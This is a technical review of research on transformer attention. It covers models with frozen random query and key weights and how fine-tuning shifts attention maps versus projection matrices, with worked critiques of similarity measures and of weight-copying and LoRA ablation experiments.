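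Let B = W_Q W_Kᵀ be the random QK product of the later head, and let M = W_V W_O be the trainable OV product of the earlier one. If the current token has embedding e_a and the token before the source has embedding e_c, the part of the score that matters here is

score = (e_a B) · (e_c M).

Training can change M but not B. If M equals B, the score for a matching token is the squared length of e_a B, which is positive unless e_a B is zero. Unrelated tokens tend to score lower. M can equal B exactly if the two heads have the same dimension, because both products then have the same maximum rank. This argument leaves out position and describes only one possible solution, but it shows why a random B isn't an obstacle.

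For instance, suppose "Mira" has embedding (1, 0) and "Lena" has (0, 1), and B maps them to (0, 2) and (−1, 0). If the earlier head copied embeddings unchanged, the query at the later "Mira" would give a score of 0 to the word after the earlier "Mira" and 2 to the word after "Lena", so the later head would attend to the wrong word. If the earlier head learns M = B, the scores become 4 and 0, and the later head attends to the right word. The later head can also learn to copy that word, because its W_V and W_O are trainable.

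The earlier head also has to use random weights to attend to the preceding token. In the first layer, training can change its queries and keys only through the token embeddings. Training could presumably give all the embeddings a shared component that the random weights and the rotary position embedding turn into a preference for the preceding position. In a trained two-layer model, Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head attending to the preceding token and a second-layer head attending to the correct answer.

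They also proved that one attention layer with random, frozen query and key weights, followed by an MLP layer, can approximate any continuous function of bounded inputs in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. The proof allows as many heads as necessary, so it doesn't show that a model of practical size will learn such a function.

### What models with random attention can learn

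Dong and colleagues also built MixiT, in which each attention head has a table of random mixing weights that stays the same for every input and throughout training. The weights don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative, but each row still sums to 1. The embeddings, W_V and the MLP layers remain trainable.

| Task | Standard model | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
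| Repeated lookup, accuracy | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Ten-digit addition, accuracy | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews, accuracy | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Memorising random pairs, accuracy | 100% | 69% | 67% |

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair again, and must produce the second. In repeated lookup, the model finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, then does the same with the result, up to 16 times. Both tasks require attention that depends on the content of the sequence. Frozen-QK can learn such attention, but MixiT cannot, because its heads mix the same positions in the same proportions whatever the sequence contains.

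Frozen-QK also comes fairly close to the standard transformer on ordinary text, though reporting the logarithm of perplexity makes the gap look smaller. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from about 16 to 22 with Frozen-QK and to 42 with MixiT. On web text, it rises from about 21 to 24 with Frozen-QK and to 59 with MixiT. The language models had at most 12 layers and read only 256 tokens at a time, so the results may not hold for large models or long texts.

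MixiT did well on tasks where fixed mixing could provide enough information. In ten-digit addition, each digit always appears in the same place. In sentiment classification, a model can often judge a review from its words taken together, without looking up any one of them. Similarly, some text classifiers in 2019 performed almost as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones.

Memorisation depended more on the MLP layers. When small models had to store 262,144 arbitrary pairs, freezing the MLP layers while training the attention reduced accuracy to 19%, compared with 69% for Frozen-QK. Part of the drop came from having only about half as many trainable parameters, but the model also stored less per trainable parameter, at 1.13 bits compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK, 2.18 for MixiT and 2.98 for the standard model.

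Frozen-QK and MixiT stored almost the same amount of information, so adapting the attention pattern to the input added little here. Training W_Q and W_K increased the amount stored by more than expected from the extra parameters alone. Dong and colleagues infer that attention and the MLP layers store information together.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested fixed patterns in larger language models of about 500 million parameters. They computed the queries and keys from random vectors or from one fixed passage, so the attention maps were the same for every input. These models kept over 92% of a standard model's average accuracy on seven language tasks. Guessing scores about 40% on these tasks, so the 92% figure overstates how much ability the models kept. Variants whose maps depended on the input were about 2 points more accurate at predicting the last word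 of a passage. Alternating fixed maps with standard attention layers closed much of the remaining gap with the standard model.

Some heads in a trained model may not need patterns that depend on the input. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), replacing a quarter of a model's heads with fixed patterns raised perplexity by less than 1%. The method selected heads by how much their patterns varied and gave each an average of its own patterns. In a model with 124 million parameters, fixing the heads' patterns worked better than removing the same heads, so the heads were still moving useful content.

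### Why the results are compatible

"Frozen" and "random" refer to different parts of the model in the attention-transfer and Frozen-QK experiments, which matters when comparing their results. At first sight, the attention-transfer results suggest that good patterns provide most of the benefit of pretraining, while the Frozen-QK results suggest that attention need not be learned at all.

| Experiment | What stays fixed | Does the pattern depend on the input? | Can training change the pattern? |
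|---|---|---|---|
| Attention copy (Li and colleagues) | The teacher's map for each image | Yes | No |
| Attention copy (as Qin and colleagues define it) | The teacher's projection weights | Yes | Yes, through the residual stream |
| Frozen-QK | Random W_Q and W_K | Yes | Yes, through the residual stream |
| MixiT | A random pattern for each head | No | No |

Frozen-QK has random query and key weights, but its attention patterns are learned. Its success is evidence that W_Q and W_K don't have to be trained, but it doesn't show that the pattern is unimportant. Performance often fell sharply when the patterns were random and the model could not change them, as with MixiT on retrieval and the ViT that copied an untrained teacher. That ViT still classified 72.7% of the images correctly, so a model can learn a good deal of useful content even with a poor pattern.

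The transfer experiments show that suitable patterns can make the remaining weights easier to train. The student still has to learn its values, output projections and MLP layers from a large set of labelled images, so the experiments don't show that patterns contain the whole ability. Frozen-QK shows that training those other weights can also produce new attention patterns, even when W_Q and W_K never change.

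## What fine-tuning changes: attention maps compared with projection weights

Fine-tuning might change an ordinary model's attention patterns while barely changing its query and key matrices, much as training does in Frozen-QK models, or it might change the matrices but leave the patterns alone. One appealing hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes the projection weights while the attention maps stay similar, so that a head attends to the same positions but outputs something different.

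Published measurements don't support a general rule about whether fine-tuning changes attention maps or projection weights more. In BERT, the maps in the lower layers mostly stay similar, but those in the upper layers shift. In one study that measured both maps and weights in the same models, the maps changed visibly while the query, key and value matrices hardly changed. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

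### Measuring a change in an attention map

The most common measure of similarity between attention maps is cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers and equals 1 if the two maps are identical. Suppose one row of a map is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) before fine-tuning and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) afterwards, where the first position is an attention sink. Fine-tuning has swapped the weights of the second and third positions, which differ by a factor of nine. The cosine similarity is still 0.8118 / 0.8182 = 0.99, because the sink contributes 0.81 to both the numerator and the denominator. Without the sink, it would be 0.22. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so the two small weights may determine most of the head's output.

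The KL divergence compares the rows as probability distributions. If p is the old row and q the new one, it is

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

For the swapped row, this is 0.09 × ln 9 + 0.01 × ln(1/9) = 0.18 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Identical rows score 0, and there is no upper limit. The table compares the original row with three possible new ones.

| New row | What changed | Cosine similarity | KL divergence (nats) |
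|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) | The two small weights swapped | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) | Both small weights doubled | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| (0.001, 0.09, 0.909) | The sink moved to the third position | 0.02 | 6.1 |

Cosine similarity can't distinguish swapping the small weights from doubling them. The KL divergence can, but a sink that moves still outweighs everything else.

Researchers often flatten each attention map into one list before computing cosine similarity, which gives concentrated rows more influence. A row with all its weight on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row spread evenly over 50 tokens has a squared length of 0.02. If the first row stays the same and the second shifts to 50 different tokens, the cosine similarity over both rows is still 0.98.

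A similarity score also needs a baseline. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compared maps from different layers of the same model using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Most values were around 0.05, which the paper describes as remarkably similar. But the swapped row above has a divergence of 0.037 nats, or 0.053 bits, so attention outside the sink could be completely reversed even with a score near 0.05. The paper also found that the layers' internal vectors remained distinct. If different layers of one model can have maps this similar, similar maps before and after fine-tuning are weak evidence that the heads still do the same thing.

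### Why a score for maps can't be set against a score for parameters

The simplest measure of how much a weight matrix has changed is the norm of the difference between the new matrix and the old one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing this by the norm of the old matrix gives the relative change. Researchers also use cosine similarity, or compare the matrices' singular values and singular vectors. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors. Each pair has a singular value, which is how much the matrix stretches a vector along the input direction.

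A weight matrix can change in a way that matters while its cosine similarity with the original stays close to 1. If a matrix has 64 singular values of 1 and training reduces one of them to zero, the cosine similarity with the original is √63 / 8, or 0.992. A head that used the lost direction to tell two kinds of token apart could no longer do so. Multiplying both W_Q and W_K by 1.1 leaves each matrix's cosine similarity with its original at exactly 1 but multiplies every attention score by 1.21. Attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, from scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, would become about 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07.

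A large change in the projection weights can also wrongly suggest that the attention maps changed. Reversing the sign of every entry in both W_Q and W_K gives each matrix a cosine similarity of −1 with the original, but the two changes cancel in the scores and every map stays the same. Fine-tuning is unlikely to do this, but it can make smaller changes to the two matrices that cancel in the same way.

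A map also depends on the text and on the vectors that earlier layers pass to the head, whereas the head's parameters do not. Each similarity score therefore needs its own baseline, such as the difference between two fine-tuning runs that reach the same accuracy. A similarity of 0.80 for maps and 0.99 for matrices, for example, doesn't mean that the maps changed 20 times as much.

### BERT changes most in its last layers

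Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on seven language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a sentence and whether one sentence follows from another. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its flattened attention maps before and after fine-tuning, averaged over up to 1,000 examples. In every task except recognising duplicate questions, the attention maps in the last two layers changed most.

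Performance rose by an average of 35.9 points. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers hold task-specific features, while earlier layers hold more basic information that the fine-tuned models reuse.

This is the best-known evidence that most attention maps change little during fine-tuning, but BERT's marker tokens weaken it. In both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, much of the attention goes to the classification marker and the separator. Kovaleva and colleagues found heads that attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words after fine-tuning on some tasks. But the weights on those words were negligible compared with the weights on the markers, so such shifts would barely change the cosine similarity, as in the swapped row.

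Sun and Marasović repeated the comparison in 2021 on five of the tasks, using both ordinary attention and effective attention, which removes the part of each row that doesn't affect the head's output. The last two layers again changed most with both kinds. They treat this as a check that effective attention captures the task. It is also some evidence that the earlier result didn't come entirely from weights with no effect.

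The agreement is less informative than it looks because the two measures are identical on short texts, and on longer texts effective attention can change when only the values change.

Other work on BERT supports only a looser kind of stability, in the types of attention pattern. *End-to-end Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction using Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) displays maps from a model fine-tuned to find names and the relations between them. It identifies four patterns in selected heads that also appear in pretrained BERT: attention to the next word, the previous word, the word itself and the end of the sentence. This visual match doesn't establish that the individual weights stayed the same. In *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) built a visual tool for comparing pretrained and fine-tuned attention within and across layers, partly because researchers knew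 less about how attention changes in fine-tuning than about attention in pretrained models.

### Maps that shift while the matrices stay close

The doctoral thesis *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) compared attention maps and parameters in the same models. Younes fine-tuned an English BERT and an Arabic one, AraBERT, to label names of people, places and organisations. The thesis calls the projection matrices "attention weights" and the maps "attention scores", so its statement that attention weights stayed fairly stable is about the matrices.

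For the maps, Younes averaged each head's cosine similarity over the whole test set. The first five layers stayed mostly unchanged, and the last four changed most. In English, many heads in the last three layers fell below 0.8. In Arabic, fewer heads fell that far, and the changes were concentrated in particular heads.

Younes compared each head's parameters before and after fine-tuning by joining its query, key and value matrices into one list. Most lists remained highly similar. The largest differences were in the first layer of the Arabic model and the first two layers of the English one, where the attention maps had changed least.

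This is close to the opposite of the claim that projection weights change while maps stay similar. It is to be expected if changes accumulate from layer to layer, because a late head's map can then change even if its own matrices stay almost the same.

Younes found evidence of such accumulation in the token vectors. The input embeddings were nearly identical to their pretrained versions, with cosine similarities close to 1. By the last layer, the similarity had fallen to 0.02 for some tokens in an Arabic example sentence, while the English tokens generally stayed more similar. These were the 15 most affected tokens in one sentence per language, so they show how large the changes could be, not their typical size.

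Fine-tuning changed individual heads in opposite directions. In the Arabic example, the most affected head went from spreading its attention over several tokens to attending mostly to the separator. In the English example, the most affected head went from attending mostly to the separator to spreading its attention over pieces of words. If the separator acts as a sink here, as it often does in BERT, fine-tuning may have made the Arabic head less active and the English head more active. An average similarity would not show this difference in direction.

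The parameter comparison leaves out W_O, so it covers only part of the OV circuit. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which alter the vectors that later heads take as input. Because it combines three matrices in one score, a change in the values could be mistaken for one in the queries or keys. The thesis also gives each head's matrices as 64 × 64, but in a BERT model of this size they should be 768 × 64. If the calculation used 64 × 64 blocks, it compared only a twelfth of the parameters.

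### Attention that shifts towards the task

A similarity score gives the size of a change but not its direction. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the direction of change in a language model fine-tuned to judge how relevant a document is to a search query. LoRA keeps the original matrices fixed and learns a small, low-rank addition to some of them.

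The study measured how much attention each head gave to certain kinds of token pair. After fine-tuning, attention between the document and the query increased in layers 8 to 22. Attention between matching words generally decreased, especially from layer 11 on, though not in the final layer. Attention sensitive to word rarity rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in layers 20 to 32.

These shifts make sense because judging relevance requires the model to combine information from the query and the document. The fall in attention to matching words suggests that the model relies less on literal overlap after fine-tuning, although earlier layers may already have moved the information about matches elsewhere. The measurements only compare attention maps, so they don't establish which shifts improved the model's judgements. They do indicate that fine-tuning changes attention. A single average over all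 heads could have missed these shifts, because it could count increases in some layers and decreases in others simply as differences.

### A small change in one Llama model and a huge one in another

In the most direct test on recent language models, the results differed greatly between models. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the parameters of four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each.

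One measure of how fine-tuning changes attention is the KL divergence from each row of the pretrained map to the same row of the fine-tuned one, averaged over rows, texts and the heads in a layer. These layer averages were about 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B and about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B.

The Llama-2-7B result is the stronger evidence that the maps are similar, but only at the lower end of its range. Swapping the two small weights in the example row gave 0.18 nats, so an average of 1 nat would be a substantial change.

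The values for Llama-3.2-1B are so large that they are hard to interpret. Raising e to the power of −KL gives the geometric mean of the ratios of new to old attention weights, with each ratio weighted by the old attention weight. At 7 nats, the weights would typically have shrunk to about 1/1,100 of their old size, and at 10 nats to about 1/22,000.

If fine-tuning replaced a row of the attention map with equal weights on all n tokens, the KL divergence could be at most ln n. That is 6.9 nats for 1,024 tokens, the longest sequence length in Li and colleagues' training settings. Taken literally, the reported divergence puts the average map in the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B further from the original than a map of equal weights could be.

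If the attention sinks moved wholesale, that could explain part of this, since moving the sink in the example row gave 6.1 nats. The figure could also be inflated by padding tokens, a difference in how the two versions handled the start of the text, or a sum where the formula has an average. Repeating the measurement without the sinks would help separate these possibilities. For now, the measurements are poor evidence of how much change there was in what the heads read from ordinary words.

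Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes because pretraining has already given them more reusable features. That may be right, but Llama-2-7B is also an older design than Llama-3.2-1B and was trained with different settings. For translation, it went through the data once in batches of 8, while Llama-3.2-1B went through it three times in batches of 32. A better test would compare models of several sizes from one family, trained with the same settings.

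### Singular values that stay put and vectors that rotate

Studies of the weight matrices find changes that could be seen as either large or small. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers.

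In the Llama model's first layer, the singular values of W_Q, W_K and W_V hardly changed at either stage, differing by at most about 0.005. But the singular vectors of an MLP matrix in the same layer rotated by 25 to 30 degrees for the leading directions and nearly 90 degrees for the last ones. Jin and colleagues state that the key and value matrices follow the same trend. Their paper is an unfinished draft with editing notes still in the text, so these results need more caution than usual.

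*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with two versions trained further, one to follow instructions and one to reason at length. In both versions, the main singular values had changed by nearly the same factor across layers and matrix types, except for a larger factor in the reasoning model's output projections. The left and right singular vectors had rotated in nearly the same way. A model with the same architecture but different pretraining data didn't show this regularity.

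He and Cao interpret the common factor as a kind of temperature control and the shared rotation as the part that encodes what the model learned. Temperature has a clear counterpart in attention, because scaling W_Q and W_K together sharpens or flattens every row of an attention map without changing the order of its weights.

The rotations are harder to interpret because singular vectors are unstable when singular values are close together. The matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 0.999) has singular values 1.001 and 0.999. The matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) has the same singular values, but its left and right singular vectors lie at 45 degrees to those of the first matrix. Corresponding entries differ by only 0.001, and the cosine similarity between the matrices is 0.999999.

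A tiny change in the matrix can therefore produce a shared rotation and leave the singular values unchanged. Large weight matrices have many singular values close together, so this may account for some of the rotation both studies report. It would also explain how the rotations could be compatible with the high cosine similarities Younes found in BERT, although the models and training methods differ.

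Jin and colleagues tried to test whether the rotations matter by restoring the original singular vectors in the fine-tuned matrices while keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Doing this in the first quarter of the layers, or for the top fifth of the singular directions, recovered 70 to 80% of performance on a version of the game with different card values. But the singular values had barely changed, so restoring the vectors nearly restores the original matrices. The result is evidence that the weight changes affected performance, but it doesn't distinguish rotation from other descriptions of the same change.

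They also propose that training favours rotation because paired rotations, such as those of W_V and W_O, can leave a head's function intact. But a pair that does so can't explain why the model performed differently. Plain gradient descent also doesn't push the weights towards such rotations, because they change neither the prediction error nor a penalty on large weights.

### The layers that change most and the layers that matter most

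Even a reliable measure of change would not show whether the changed parts produce the model's answers. Li and colleagues compared the changed parts with those that produce the answers by using edge attribution patching to estimate the importance of edges in the fine-tuned models. An edge is a connection from one component, such as a head or an MLP layer, to a later one.

1. They made a corrupted version of each input by masking the information the task needed: the words that expressed sentiment, the answer in a passage, or the whole English sentence to be translated.
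2. For each edge, they took the difference between the activations in the original and corrupted runs.
3. They multiplied this difference by the gradient of the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor. The product estimates the effect of patching the edge without running a separate experiment for each one.
4. They kept the 400 edges with the largest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

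Actual patching supported the ranking. Replacing the values carried by the top 400 edges with those from the corrupted run reduced performance by 79 to 86%, depending on the model and task. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44 to 67%, so the selected edges mattered more, but the random ones had a substantial effect too.

Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes were. Li and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy, which is 1 if a quantity is spread evenly over all layers and 0 if it is all in one. Equal shares in four of 16 layers would give 0.5. The entropy was 0.40 to 0.74 for the importance scores and higher for the attention changes.

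The layers whose attention maps changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues describe the size of a change as weakly related to its causal relevance, based largely on comparing the two distributions layer by layer.

An early example of the same mismatch comes from BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with equal weights on every token, leaving its values in place. For two tasks that compare sentences, the fine-tuned models relied on the same two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth. These heads attended strongly to words that occurred in both sentences. Yet fine-tuning had changed the attention maps most in the last two layers. A head that already matches words after pretraining may be useful for comparing sentences without much adjustment.

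Some attention patterns were not needed, whether or not fine-tuning had changed them. Equalising the attention weights of certain heads improved performance on every task, with gains of 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points from the best single head. Equalising the whole first layer improved one task by 3.2 points. These gains are small, and one of the tasks had few examples, but they are further evidence against treating a distinctive attention map as a sign that a head is important.

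Li and colleagues' importance scores measure what the fine-tuned model uses, not what made it better than the pretrained one. A component may not need to change if it was already essential to the pretrained model. The scores also include MLP layers, while the KL divergence covers only attention, and averaging over a layer can hide one important head that changed a lot. If moving sinks account for much of the divergence, the layers with the largest values may not be those where attention to ordinary words changed most.

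A head's characteristic pattern was also an unreliable guide to its importance. Li and colleagues identified induction heads by where they attend in repeated sequences of random tokens, then checked how many were among the heads on important edges. In GPT-2 small, the overlap figures imply that 19 of 24 induction heads were important for one question-answering dataset. About 18 would be expected by chance, because 109 of the model's 144 heads counted as important. For short film reviews, 80 heads counted as important, but only two were induction heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Copying from earlier text helps little in judging sentiment, so a head can keep its distinctive pattern and contribute little to the task.

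Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at a different kind of task, and the drop tended to be larger when the two tasks had more of their important components in common. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components and fine-tuned only the remaining parameters, the models recovered part of the lost performance. Changes to the shared components had therefore caused some of the damage, however large or small those changes looked in the attention maps.

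## Which changed projections produce the new behaviour

Researchers test which fine-tuning changes produce the new behaviour by copying changed matrices into the original model, freezing some matrices during training, or removing individual changes afterwards. The results often point to the content side of attention, but most of these experiments also let the attention patterns change.

Shao and Wu (2025) hypothesise in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* that the output projection, W_O, is the most important source, and perhaps the only one, of a language model's ability to reason through difficult problems.

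### Copying W_O into a base model

Shao and Wu compared open-weight base models with versions that had learned to reason from solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. For each kind of matrix, they calculated the norm of the difference between the two versions. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, W_O changed at least twice as much as any other kind. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, W_O changed the second most, but still more than W_Q, W_K or W_V.

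These are raw norms, which grow with the number of entries in a matrix. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, W_O has 1,536 × 1,536 entries per layer, while W_K and W_V have 1,536 × 256 each because several heads share one set of keys and values. If every entry changed by the same amount, the norm for W_O would be √6, or about 2.4, times as large as the norm for W_K. In the two larger models, the factor would be about 2.2. Matrix size alone could therefore explain why the norm is larger for W_O than for W_K and W_V, but not why it is larger than for W_Q, which has the same shape as W_O, or for the MLP matrices, which have more entries.

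For a more direct test, Shao and Wu copied one group of matrices at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model into its base model, without further training. They evaluated the resulting models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Matrices from the reasoning model | Problems solved | Accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2 | 0.067 | 2,421 |
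| W_O | 6 | 0.200 | 5,418 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 0 | 0.000 | 2,058 |
| MLP matrices | 0 | 0.000 | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 7 | 0.233 | 11,892 |

With only W_O replaced, the base model solved almost as many problems as the reasoning model. But the numbers are very small. If the edited model kept both of the base model's correct answers, four problems changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Even if the edit had no real effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The drop from two problems to none after replacing W_Q, W_K and W_V is even weaker evidence.

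The comparison also doesn't separate attention patterns from content. Copying W_Q, W_K and W_V moves the whole QK circuit but only half of the OV circuit, so the reasoning model's value vectors pass through the base model's W_O. A cleaner test would copy W_Q and W_K in one run, and W_V and W_O in another. Copying W_O can also change the attention patterns in later layers.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, copying W_O made the answers longer but did not noticeably improve accuracy. Shao and Wu suspected that the two versions' normalisation parameters, which rescale the vectors entering each layer, no longer matched, but copying those parameters along with W_O did not help. W_O may mainly have made the small model write longer solutions, which gave it more chances to reach the right answer.

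### Training W_O while most of the model stays frozen

Because the copying test failed at 7 billion parameters, Shao and Wu tried training only parts of larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. In every run they also trained the normalisation parameters, the token embeddings and the output head (the unembedding matrix), because training did not converge otherwise. Besides AIME, they tested the models on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

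| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings and output head | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| The same, plus W_O | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| The same, plus W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| Whole model | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

The best evidence for W_O is the difference between the second and third rows. Adding W_O to the trained parts raised all three scores substantially, and the resulting model solved 11 AIME problems, the same number as when the whole model was trained. This run trained about 3.2 billion of the 32.8 billion parameters, and each training step took less than a third of the time.

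On GPQA, however, training only W_O gained just 3.5 points over the original model, while training everything gained 10.6. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so this result depends less on a few lucky answers than the AIME result does. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The two methods scored equally on AIME, but on GPQA training only W_O scored 0.485 and training everything scored 0.530.

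No run trained W_Q, W_K and W_V while freezing W_O, and none trained only an MLP matrix of similar size. The experiment therefore shows that training W_O, together with the embeddings and output head, can produce much of the improvement, but training other matrices might have worked just as well. The attention patterns could also change in every run, as they do in models with frozen random query and key weights.

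Shao and Wu also tested which projections a 64-layer model needed for ordinary conversation by setting all the parameters of one projection to zero in layers 5 to 30. The model still gave meaningful replies without either W_V or W_O, but produced nonsense without either W_Q or W_K. They conjecture that W_O is mainly for reasoning, while the other parts of the model handle conversation.

This test can't isolate the role of W_O, because setting either W_V or W_O to zero stops the attention layer from writing anything. Setting W_Q or W_K to zero makes all the scores equal, so each head writes an average of the values at every position it can read. The model was apparently less impaired by losing the attention output in those layers than by receiving output from uniform patterns. The evidence is informal because the reported results describe replies in one conversation, though Shao and Wu observed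 similar results in others.

### Removing one LoRA change at a time

Another approach is to fine-tune several projections and then remove the change to each one. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They trained LoRA additions to W_Q, W_K and W_V, but not to W_O or the MLP layers, on four datasets covering Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue.

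In one experiment, researchers removed the addition to one projection in each attention layer, kept the other two, and recorded how much the probability of the fine-tuned model's preferred next token changed. They then scaled the average effects to total 100%. The values accounted for about 46%, and the queries and keys for about 27% each. The values' share ranged from 44.3% to 47.7% across the four datasets. W_V and W_K are the same size in this model, so the larger effect of W_V doesn't come from having more parameters.

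Zuo and colleagues describe the value projection as dominant, and it does have the largest share of any single projection. But W_Q and W_K together determine the attention pattern, and their combined share is 54%, so by this measure the changes to the pattern had slightly more effect than the changes to the values.

Even this sum isn't a measurement of their joint effect. If q and k are the original query and key, and Δq and Δk the changes to them, the new score is

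(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk.

Removing the query change removes Δq · k and Δq · Δk from the score, and removing the key change removes q · Δk and Δq · Δk. Adding the two effects therefore counts Δq · Δk twice. Δq · k and q · Δk can also cancel. If Δq · k is 1, q · Δk is −1 and Δq · Δk is 0, removing either change alone alters the score by 1, but removing both leaves it the same. Zuo and colleagues would have to remove both changes at once to measure how much the new patterns matter.

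The measure also counts any change in probability, whether or not fine-tuning improved the prediction. Removing a value change in an early layer can alter later attention patterns, so the 46% isn't purely an effect of content.

Zuo and colleagues also intervened on the outputs of whole layers. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the effect and attention layers for 41.6%, although only the attention layers had LoRA additions. The MLP layers can contribute because they process what the attention layers write. However, the MLP share was also 56 to 60% in reference measurements without LoRA, so most of it probably reflects how much the model depends on its MLP layers in general.

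### Why training W_V may work better than training W_K

Training a single projection from the start avoids the problem of adding up separate removals. In *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train different combinations of W_Q, W_K and W_V in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy with rank-8 LoRA on three of their tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions, and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

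| Model and task | W_Q | W_K | W_V | W_Q, W_K | W_Q, W_V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.922 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.820 | 0.827 |
| Llama, duplicate questions | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Llama, inference | 0.802 | 0.660 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

In all 16 combinations of model, task and rank, training W_V alone gave higher accuracy than training W_Q or W_K alone, and in 13 it also gave higher accuracy than training both together. The differences were large for inference but tiny for sentiment. Training W_K in addition to W_Q and W_V made little difference.

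Yao and colleagues explain part of this with an argument about gradients, which assumes that all three matrices start close to zero. The attention scores depend on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so the gradient for W_Q contains W_K as a factor, and the gradient for W_K contains W_Q. Both gradients also contain W_V, because changing where a head attends makes little difference while its values are almost zero. The gradient for W_V instead contains the attention weights, which sum to 1 from the beginning.

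If each projection were the single number 0.01 and everything else had a size of about 1, the gradient for W_V would be about 1, while those for W_Q and W_K would be about 0.0001. W_V would therefore start to grow before the other two. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training followed this order.

The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, because W_Q and W_K are not close to zero in a pretrained model. In LoRA, only the additions start at zero. The gradient for an addition to W_Q contains the whole pretrained W_K, so it can be large from the first step.

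They also derive an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training two of three equally large matrices gives a bound √(2/3), or about 82%, as large as training all three. This favours training fewer matrices, but not W_V over W_K, since training either one alone gives the same bound.

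A separate analysis of very wide models suggests that W_V should learn faster than W_Q and W_K. Yao and colleagues therefore froze W_K and gave W_V a learning rate 2, 4 or 8 times that of W_Q. With rank-8 LoRA on a small inference dataset, this gave accuracies of 71.8% to 76.1%, compared with 70.8% when all three projections were trained. The method failed badly in some runs that trained the full matrices instead of LoRA additions. On the larger inference dataset, which has three labels, accuracy at ratios of 4 and 8 was 35.4%, close to chance, compared with 86.7% when all three were trained normally.

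These results are useful for deciding which matrices to train. They don't show that ordinary fine-tuning works mainly through W_V, because training that updates every matrix may reach a different solution.

### Value-only training and in-context learning

Freezing W_Q and W_K may also help a model keep abilities that fine-tuning would otherwise damage, such as in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples it is given. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studied how this ability is affected by training a model to do one task without examples in the prompt.

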